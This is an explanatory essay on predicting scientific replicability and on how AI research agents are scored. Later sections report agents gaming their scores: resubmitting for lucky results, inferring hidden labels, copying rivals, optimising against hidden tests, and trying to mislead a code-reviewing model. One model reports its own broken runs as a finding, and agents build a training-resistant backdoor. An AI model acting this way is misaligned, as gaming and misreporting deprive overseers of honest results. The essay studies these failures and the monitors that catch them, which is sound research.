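Synthetic Markets, built at Pennsylvania State University, is a prediction market whose traders are all bots. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version trained on the outcomes of 402 replications. A program reduces each paper to 41 features, including details of its statistical evidence, authors, journal and funding. Each bot starts out representing one past study and bids on new papers with similar features. It buys only "will replicate" contracts if its study replicated, and only "will not replicate" contracts otherwise. Training keeps the bots that make money and adds slightly altered copies of them.

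A formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule sets the price. In its standard form, if the bots have bought *y* contracts for replication and *n* against, the price of a "will replicate" contract is

1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*y* − *n*)/*b*</sup>)

where *b* controls how far each purchase moves the price. With *b* at 20, the price starts at 0.50 and reaches 0.62 once the bots have bought ten more contracts for replication than against. The final price is the paper's score.

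MACROSCORE, a University of Southern California project, placed each paper in a network of other research. According to Cohen's *The Reproducibility Crisis in Science*, the team used data from more than 250 million papers to build a knowledge graph, a map of the links between papers, authors and references, and attached details from individual papers, such as sample sizes and effect sizes. The project also planned to use social media, according to its *Scoring Scientific Research* page.

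A+, from the company Two Six, focused on the paper's own text. *Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research* (Gelman, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system by the company's researchers. The system extracted sample sizes, excluded participants, payments to participants and 25 kinds of statistical result from a PDF. It also measured how readable, subjective and positive the writing was, then arranged everything into a diagram of the paper's argument.

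Early results looked good. The Southern California team reported state-of-the-art performance in 2022, and the early Two Six system classified 10 of 11 test papers correctly. But 7 of those 11 had failed to replicate, so a program that predicted failure every time would have got 7 right. The system's predictions also used only two features, the p-value and whether the paper reported an effect size. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.)

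None of the three systems was consistently effective in SCORE's own evaluation. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems' scores matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The developers designed the systems to predict experts' assessments of replicability, which were far more plentiful than replications. A system trained this way may learn what makes a finding look credible to experts, including the features that mislead them.

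In a later experiment by Chakravorti and colleagues, bots priced 30 SCORE claims that they had not seen in training, and every price fell between 0.61 and 0.76. The bots therefore predicted that all 30 would replicate, but only 17 did. When human researchers traded alongside the bots, prices ranged from 0.35 to 0.90, but only 16 predictions were correct. Chakravorti and colleagues had tuned the bots for this mixed market, so bots trading alone might do better with other settings.

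### How the Brier score works

Counting correct predictions treats a forecast of 51 percent the same as one of 99 percent. The Brier score avoids this by averaging the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the claim replicates, and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't.

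A forecaster who gives every claim a probability of 0.5 is always off by 0.5, so the score is always 0.5², or 0.25. This makes 0.25 a natural baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing about the claims. Picking numbers at random between 0 and 1 is worse, with an expected score of about 0.33.

*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) points out that the Brier score is strictly proper, so forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who thinks a claim has a 70 percent chance of replicating can expect 0.21 by saying 0.7 but 0.30 by saying 1. The Brier score doesn't give the same incentive to researchers whose papers are being assessed, who may want a high forecast whether or not it is accurate.

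The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of claims that replicate, and it peaks at 0.25 when half replicate. Resolution is higher when claims with different forecasts replicate at different rates. Calibration error measures how far those rates are from the forecasts.

Suppose a program forecasts a 0.9 chance of replication for ten claims, of which seven replicate, and a 0.3 chance for another ten, of which three replicate. Half of all the claims replicate, so uncertainty is 0.25. Each group's replication rate is 0.2 away from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. The first group's forecast is 0.2 too high and the second's is right, so the average squared calibration error is 0.02. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.02, or 0.23. Forecasts of 1 and 0 would have ranked the claims equally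 well but scored 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 for every claim.

### Three rounds of a public challenge

The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to anyone through its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). The challenge gave teams the outcomes of hundreds of earlier replications and asked them to score new claims from 0 to 1. For each claim, teams received its text, information about the article, and the effect size and p-value when available. One claim was that people who saw more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time.

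| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with replication results | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams whose best entry beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate of the bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

In the first round, every team scored worse than the constant guess but better than random numbers. The Center for Open Science found that about half the claims replicated, regardless of how much confidence the teams had given them. Because the forecasts had almost no resolution, those far from 0.5 mostly added calibration error.

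The Center released the first round's outcomes for training, and scores improved in the second round. A preprint on the two rounds, also titled *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that median accuracy rose from 51 to 63 percent. The median AUC for telling apart claims that did and didn't replicate rose from 0.53 to 0.66. Mody and colleagues report an AUC of 0.76 for both human methods, but on a different and much smaller set of replications. According to the preprint, the best models did as well as or better than earlier efforts, depending on which claims are compared.

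The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different replication project. The teams still separated strong claims from weak ones fairly well, but the Center for Open Science found that claims with very high scores replicated much less often than predicted. The Center suggests that teams may have expected a replication rate like that of the earlier rounds, which was up to 9 percentage points higher. That alone can't explain much, since raising otherwise well-calibrated forecasts by 0.09 adds only about 0.008 to the Brier score. Overconfidence about particular claims probably mattered more. With only 41 claims, whether several of the teams scored above or below 0.25 could also be due to luck.

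The comparison also slightly overstates the teams' performance, because it uses each team's best entry, chosen after the outcomes were known. In the first round, a team could submit three entries.

Before the third round, the Center said that automated prediction would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable answer to the shortage of reviewers. To reach that in the second round, the models would have had to be considerably better at distinguishing claims that replicate from claims that don't, as well as better calibrated. If a fifth of claims replicate at 78 percent, a fifth at 33 percent and the rest at about 55 percent, resolution is only about 0.02, and even perfectly calibrated forecasts with that much separation would score around 0.23.

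In August 2026 the Center promised a fuller analysis for the autumn, including a comparison of the challenge entries with SCORE's own automated predictions. The analysis does not seem to have appeared by early December.

### A formula that rivals the market

Ordinary statistics may capture much of what can be predicted about replication. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* tested a measure based on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. In a pooled sample of earlier replications, this measure had a Brier score of 0.216, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets. These scores aren't directly comparable with the challenge results because the claims were different.

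The original study's statistics help predict whether a finding will replicate. Suppose a study's estimate of an effect is exactly right, and someone repeats the study with the same sample size. The repeat has about a 50 percent chance of reaching the usual threshold of p = 0.05 if the original only just reached it, and about a 91 percent chance if the original p-value was 0.001. The real chances are usually lower because published estimates tend to be too large, but a small p-value is still a good sign if the researchers obtained it honestly.

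A complex AI system therefore needs to predict more accurately than both a constant guess and this kind of formula. Otherwise, using information about authors, journals and writing style makes the score more expensive to produce and gives people new ways to game it, without making it more accurate.

### Findings can be reliable in different ways

SCORE also tested two other kinds of reliability, reproducibility and robustness. A finding is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, and robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data give similar results.

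The Center for Open Science reports that 74 percent of 143 papers were at least approximately reproducible and 54 percent were precisely reproducible. Among papers with both data and code shared, the figures were 91 and 77 percent. To test robustness, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. About 74 percent of their analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34 percent gave nearly the same effect size.

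In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found that the three measures were only weakly related, with pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because the project chose papers for robustness tests partly by whether they had reproduced. The underlying relationships may be somewhat stronger, because a single replication is a noisy test and noise weakens correlations.

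Weak relationships are still plausible because the tests can detect different problems. A fluke result with tidy data and code will reproduce perfectly but fail to replicate in a new sample. A large, real effect may replicate easily even though the original authors lost their data, so no one can check the original analysis.

Because the measures are only weakly related, a single credibility score can rank research differently depending on how much weight it gives each measure. Abatayo and colleagues estimate that education research has a replicability of 0.63 and a reproducibility of 0.25, compared with 0.43 and 0.70 for economics. With equal weights, economics scores higher, by 0.57 to 0.44. If replicability counts for three quarters of the score, education scores higher, by 0.54 to 0.50. The estimates are too uncertain to rank the two fields, particularly since only 13 education papers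 had replications, but the ranking would depend on the weights even if these figures were exact.

With separate scores, users could at least see which kind of reliability a claim has. A policymaker deciding whether to extend a programme to a new city would care most about replicability, while an editor checking for coding mistakes would care more about reproducibility.

### Once authors want a high score

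In all these tests, the papers' authors had no reason to raise a predicted replication score. SCORE's papers were published before the programme began, and nobody in the later challenge used the entries to decide whom to hire or fund. The results therefore show how well the systems worked when nobody was trying to game them. If journals began to require a high score, authors would have several ways to get one.

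Some ways to raise a paper's predicted chance of replicating would be trivial. The early Two Six system used the presence of an effect size as one of its two predictors, and an author can add an effect size in minutes. Synthetic Markets uses information about authors and journals, so adding a well-known co-author might raise the prediction. Writing style could also affect it. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* examined an earlier model trained on the text of 388 replicated studies and found that its predictions correlated with language style, which does not cause a finding to replicate. That model's training data also contained duplicate entries.

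P-values are more informative than style, but researchers can manipulate them. Suppose a researcher runs ten independent analyses where there is no real effect and reports only the one with the smallest p-value. The chance that this p-value is below 0.01 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, rather than 1 percent. A predictor that relies on small p-values would give its highest scores to some findings that are almost certain to fail to replicate.

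Researchers can raise the score honestly by studying safer questions. A study showing that people take longer to read longer sentences would replicate almost every time and teach readers very little. Tyner and colleagues note that nobody knows the best replication rate for research. A low rate may be acceptable in exploratory work, which involves many false leads and an occasional large reward, but findings that guide policy need a higher one. They also warn that a result can replicate and still be misinterpreted, because the original study and the replication may share the same faulty measure or hidden cause.

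Suppose one laboratory runs ten safe studies, each with a 95 percent chance of replicating, and another runs ten risky ones, each with a 20 percent chance. If a risky finding that replicates is worth ten times as much as a safe one, the risky laboratory's expected output is worth about twice as much (20 against 9.5). Ranking the laboratories by predicted replication would still put the risky one far below the safe one, even if the predictions were perfect.

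The scores could do less harm if people used them only to decide which claims to check next. Even a predictor with an AUC of 0.66 could help a funder choose replications, and each replication would test the prediction. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times that the systems were picking up "some kind of signal" but would need to be much more accurate to be used on their own.

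Another contest, the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, asks teams to forecast the results of randomised trials from the trials' analysis plans. Its first round opens in December 2026. Using analysis plans removes some of the features that authors could manipulate, such as p-values and discussion sections. But a funder still couldn't use the forecasts to measure a trial's quality, because a trial whose result is easy to predict may be the least worth running.

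## Numerical scores for AI research agents

In the replication tests, the authors didn't know that anyone would score their papers. But a research agent often gets a score after every attempt, along with instructions to raise it. It can make hundreds of attempts in a few days, so it has a good chance of finding any weakness in the scoring that it could exploit.

### How the loop works

Developers call the simplest version of this set-up autoresearch. Askarbekuly and colleagues took their version from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agents ran hundreds of unattended experiments to improve a 630-line program for training a language model.

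The agent starts with a program that it may edit and a scoring script that it may not. It makes a change, runs the program and reads the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the previous version and tries something else. The loop ends when the time or money runs out, or when the score stops improving. Larger versions run several agents at once, let them read one another's results and rank their submissions on a leaderboard.

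Reinforcement learning uses the score to update the language model. A research agent's loop uses it only to choose which version of the work to keep and what the agent reads before its next attempt, so the model itself doesn't have to change. This can still favor work that games the score, because the loop keeps whatever raised it, whether or not the research improved. The agent can also reason about how the scoring works and plan around it.

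### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) gave a loop of this kind the open AI safety problem of training a strong language model on unreliable labels from a weaker one. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study this as a small-scale version of that challenge. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

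The score was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR), which compares the strong model, the student, with its weak teacher and with the best result it could be expected to reach:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same student after training on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A method that brings the student to 75 percent has a PGR of 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, and one that leaves the student at 58 percent has a PGR of −0.1. Because the gap is only 20 points, each percentage point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05, so small fluctuations in accuracy look larger on the PGR scale.

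Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, for a total of 800 hours. They shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

Some of the agents' ideas were simple and sensible. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower rate, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another gave more weight to labels that agreed with patterns inside the student, rewarded the student for answering consistently when the two options swapped places, and reached 0.93.

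The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 still overstates the agents' advantage as researchers. The people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours. The agents also received scores on the test data throughout. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could keep whatever did well on those particular examples. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set (data for choosing between methods), so it was not a true held-out test.

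The score alone also did little to keep the agents' ideas varied. In the main run, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their best PGR was almost three times the human result instead of four times.

### Hacks that nobody predicted

The agents also hacked the score in ways the researchers had not foreseen. Some found shortcuts in the data. In a second task, checking answers to maths problems, the most common answer was usually right, so one agent had the student choose it and ignored the teacher. In a third, where the student had to predict whether a piece of code was correct, agents ran the code instead. Others exploited the scoring server by training many copies of the student from different random starting points and keeping whichever happened to score highest, or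 by changing individual predictions and using the change in score to infer the correct labels. When the researchers patched the set-up, the agents found new hacks.

Running code to find out whether it works raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) without using the weak teacher. This is a good way to test code, but it counts as hacking here because the researchers wanted to learn how a strong model can benefit from a weak teacher.

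A test on unfamiliar data didn't reliably expose the shortcuts. Wen and colleagues included harder problems from other sources in the maths test and harder questions in the coding test, but the patterns the agents exploited held there too. They had chosen the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to hack. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, adds that the company detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

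Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same hacks, because they could do most of the preparation without submitting anything. For example, agents trying to extract labels first worked out which five predictions they were least sure of and used their submissions on those. A limit tight enough to stop this would also leave honest agents with very little feedback.

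### Do the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods that agents had found on the chat task and applied them to maths and coding, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

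This is better evidence of a real discovery than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks. It also shows how much can depend on the choice of task. A laboratory that had tested the second method only on maths would have had good reason to think it worked generally.

The researchers then tried one idea on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The model's score on a held-out evaluation rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the idea as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives its PGR as 0.78, well below the record. The team tested only this idea and used a simple technique to read the model's preferences, so other methods might still succeed. But so far, the agents' near-perfect score on small models has not led to a measurable improvement in a commercial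 model.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described a loop with stronger protections. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and complying with "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip.

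Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. The score for a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results from the *n* benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another, the ordinary average is 50 percent, but the geometric mean is only 30 percent. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the combined score is zero. An agent therefore gained little by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

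The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't extract labels by changing individual predictions. Before each run, another AI model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged general abilities. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each behaviour completely hidden.

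The best methods closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap. All ten beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also did better in almost every comparison on Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds adversarial conversations with another to draw out bad behaviour. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so using several benchmarks seems to have helped.

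The agents also outscored 28 experienced safety researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to develop an idea. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each behaviour. Chen and colleagues note that the highest of 150 noisy scores is biased upwards, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It is better evidence that making many attempts is useful than that the agents have better ideas.

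A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its code. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its behaviour, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. The true rate may be higher because the count includes only cheating that the monitor caught, largely from the agents' written reasoning.

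The same approach came close to matching production training at closing the safety gap. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that their best training data closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This result is harder to interpret than those for the small models because the agents were trying to raise the Petri score, which had served as an independent check in the small-model tests. The 65 percent is also the best of more than 50 attempts, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

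### A score that ran out

Three 2026 case studies by Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, show how much an agent's conduct can depend on its score. In each, four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. A hidden test scored every submission, and all the agents could read the results on a leaderboard. The researchers also copied an agent's conversation at intervals and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve.

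In the first study, the agents had to teach a model invented bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could supply the rest of a bundle when given part of it. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The interviews revealed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's, and another had started optimising directly against the hidden test. A third had decided that the hidden test was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. These lapses didn't spoil the overall result, but they were not visible in the score.

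In the most successful run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make it survive later training. Their methods reached the maximum score almost at once, so the score could no longer measure improvement. The agents then devised harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and eventually found a backdoor that ordinary further training didn't remove. Much the same thing happened when the researchers repeated the run with one fewer agent.

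Arcadia Impact thinks the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer pursue the score. This is plausible, but the task also had a clear purpose, and the agents could test for themselves whether their work served it. On a vaguer problem, agents without a usable score might stop or invent tests that are easy to pass.

In the third study, the agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had "parasitised" the AI safety community. Language models judged the post. The agents quickly worked out how the judges behaved and concluded that the scores were noisy, so they resubmitted nearly identical text to get a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, little had changed except the wording and sentence order. The researchers then asked for better research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A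 second run, with a different Claude model and no intervention, had the same outcome.

The agents could do the work. After one restarted without its earlier conversation, it stopped resubmitting rivals' work and began collecting data from an online forum. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to pursuing a higher score. The task may have encouraged some of this behavior, since telling agents to argue for a fixed conclusion suggests that the evidence matters less than the result.

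### The best of a hundred identical submissions

Resubmitting the same work tends to raise its score because a leaderboard keeps the highest result. Suppose a blog post deserves a 6, and the judge's scores for it are normally distributed around 6 with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 100 identical submissions would score about 8.5 on average, with the extra 2.5 points due entirely to luck.

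| Identical submissions | Expected best score | Points due to luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 3.2 |

Suppose another agent does real research and writes a post that deserves a 7. If it submits once, it has only about an 8 percent chance of beating the best of the 100 resubmissions. An agent optimizing only for leaderboard rank would gain more by resubmitting than by improving the post, unless it could improve the post a lot.

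Most of the gain from luck comes from the first few extra submissions. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 removes only 0.7 points of that gain, and ten submissions still add 1.5 points. This may partly explain why only very tight limits worked in the April experiment, although some of the hacks in that experiment didn't depend on luck.

Even if a test always gives the same submission the same score, an agent can make small, meaningless changes and keep the version that happens to do best. In one personal project, a programmer had Claude Fable write a program that redraws pictures as polygons, and told it that the real goal was to do well on a hidden set of images. Of its 20 submissions, the last 13 were the same algorithm with different random numbers. But the instructions also required 20 submissions, so the agent may partly have been filling its quota after running out of ideas.

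### Agents that hacked less

Selecting agents for higher scores doesn't always make them game the metric more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system in which one agent rewrites the code of another. The rewrites changed the program that controls what the language models read, which ideas they pursue and which results they submit. The models themselves stayed the same throughout.

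Each version of the agent worked on a set of engineering problems and could see a public score for its solutions. The researchers' system then graded the final solutions on private data and kept a rewrite of the agent only if it raised the average private grade. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A commercial agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

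Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on a type of task that had not been used in the selection. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and they saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then inserted the kernels into the training of three real models to see how much of the speed-up remained. By their measure, the original agent hacked the score in 55 percent of 38 cases, a version from the middle of the run in 39 percent, and the final version in 32 percent. The human-built agent did so in 39 percent.

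These percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is fairly large, but the three-case difference between the final version and the human-built agent could easily be chance. The researchers measured hacking along only one series of rewrites. The final agent also still hacked the score about a third of the time.

They could not identify which rewrites reduced the hacking. One added a standing reminder that private data would decide the final score, so general solutions were better. Another added a rule against picking lucky results, but it never changed which solution the agent chose. A third repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test failed, although the agent might have looked for a way to exploit the fault.

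The design probably matters, because an agent that exploited quirks in the public score would usually do worse on the private data, so the system tended to reject rewrites that encouraged such exploits. Arcadia Impact's agents, by contrast, saw their score on the hidden test after every submission. The result therefore supports selecting agents on data they can't optimise against, but it gives no assurance about agents that can see the score they are judged on.

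### Mathematical search and formal proof

Scores in mathematics seem harder to dispute, but this depends on what the scoring program checks. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2025, uses language models to write and revise programs that search for mathematical objects, such as an efficient arrangement of points or a function with an extreme property. A separate program scores each result, and AlphaEvolve builds on the programs whose results score best. Askarbekuly and colleagues note that this approach leaves finding a sound metric to a human expert.

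Experts can easily leave gaps in scoring code. In 2025, the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it sometimes exploited flaws in the code instead of solving the problem. One kind of flaw was checking a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere.

For example, suppose a function must stay positive between 0 and 1, and the scoring program tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function

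*f*(*x*) = 0.1 − sin²(100π*x*)

equals 0.1 at every one of those 101 points, so it passes. Halfway between any two of them it equals −0.9, and it is negative over about 80 percent of the interval. A person would be unlikely to choose this function by accident, but a program that searches for high scores may well find something like it. The scoring program could close the gap by also calculating how steeply the function can fall between test points.

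A formal proof checker, such as the one in the proof language Lean, doesn't rely on sampling. A claim that the function above is positive everywhere would fail, because no valid proof of it exists. Resubmitting the same proof doesn't help either, because the checker returns the same result each time.

An agent can still look for ways around the rules. Lean lets users mark an unfinished step with a placeholder or add a new assumption, so anyone who uses it as a score has to reject proofs that depend on either. The formal statement can also be wrong. For example, when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translation of a hard theorem about differences could therefore be trivial, and a valid proof of it would not prove the original theorem.

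Formal proof checking also gives an agent less guidance than a numerical score does. AlphaEvolve can score one arrangement of points slightly higher than another and build on the better one, but a proof checker rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects a hopeless one. Developers who want to reward partial progress have to add another score, such as the number of intermediate results proved, and an agent may be able to raise that score by proving easy results that don't help.

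### Research that people have to grade

Most research has no proof checker, and existing benchmarks cover only part of it. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment closed 97 percent of their gap, but they worked on a different problem and had a score to guide them at every step. Neither figure measures how well AI does research in general.

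Epoch AI also gave models tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch's researchers judged the results against a rubric, a list of what they would expect from an employee. A model's score was the share of those items it met, so 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over.

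In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. The paper explains that this doesn't put them 65 percent of the way to automating the work, because the items they satisfied may have been the easier ones. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A score based on the number of completed experiments or significant-looking findings would have rewarded this.

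Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so their index scores gave no reason to expect such a gap.

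The index may still be accurate about what its benchmarks measure. Many of those benchmarks pose problems with definite answers, while Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather context, choose what matters and present it well. The gap may differ at other organisations, since all the tasks came from Epoch, and a model that happened to suit its way of working would have had an advantage. A rubric is also a proxy, and applying it takes a lot of staff time. An agent that made hundreds of attempts against it would probably find ways to satisfy some items without doing better work.

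Laboratories could save time by having models grade their own work, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output even when the human version was better. An agent that scored drafts itself could therefore discard a person's good draft and keep a worse one of its own.

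## Training AI on predicted scientific impact

The agents that Chen and colleagues studied could test an idea in about half an hour. Most research ideas take months to test, and in some fields no quick experiment could score them. Developers who want AI systems to propose better ideas therefore train a reward model to judge ideas before anyone tests them. Better ideas would help, since *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated economics papers with human ones and found that weak ideas held the AI papers back more than weak execution did.

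A reward model needs many examples of good and bad ideas. Expert ratings are scarce, but published papers already have citation counts.

### Learning from pairs of papers

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to predict which of two papers has more citations, then used such a judge to train an idea generator.

They started with 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, so that neither benefited from a busier field or more time to collect citations. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30 percent of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but one with 50 and 40 would not. This left 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them in physics.

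The judge is a language model that reads the two papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons in writing, and picks one paper. In training it gets a reward of 1 if that paper has more citations and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on why the paper was cited, so the judge can use any feature of the text that predicts citations.

In the tests, the judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and had to be right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25 percent.

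| Pairs judged correctly | Main test | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model before training | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| The same model after training | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| 30-billion-parameter model before training | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| The same model after training | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, with no special training | 81.6% | not reported |

Training clearly taught the models something about citations. The larger judge beat GPT-5.4 by only 11 pairs in 1,000, which could be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science. A small model that matches GPT-5.4 is still useful, because training a generator takes a huge number of judgements.

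The test pairs were easier than the training pairs. In the main test, the citation counts in each pair had to differ by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count, so the accuracy figures are little evidence of how well the judge handles closer pairs. The counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, roughly 7 to 19 months after publication, so that test measures how well the judge predicts early citations. These are a poor guide to novel work that is recognised slowly.

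Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on 541 pairs matched by author and on 245 pairs with very similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so differences between authors or broad topics can't explain everything the judge learned.

### A tournament among ideas

The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes titles and abstracts for eight possible follow-up papers. The judge compares each idea with every other one, and an idea's reward is its win rate:

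*r*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> *s*(*i*, *j*) ÷ (*G* − 1)

Here *G* is the number of ideas in the group, and *s*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if idea *i* beats idea *j* and 0 if it loses. With four ideas there are six comparisons, which might turn out like this:

| Idea | Beats | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 |
| B | C and D | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| C | D | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |
| D | none | 0 ÷ 3 = 0 |

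Training makes the generator more likely to write ideas like A and B and less likely to write ideas like C and D. The average reward is always 0.5, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The reward therefore ranks the ideas within a group but doesn't measure whether any of them is worth pursuing, so A would still get 1 if all four were poor.

Tong and colleagues used the smaller judge for this step, the one with 77.3 percent accuracy on the main test.

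### Who decides whether the ideas are better

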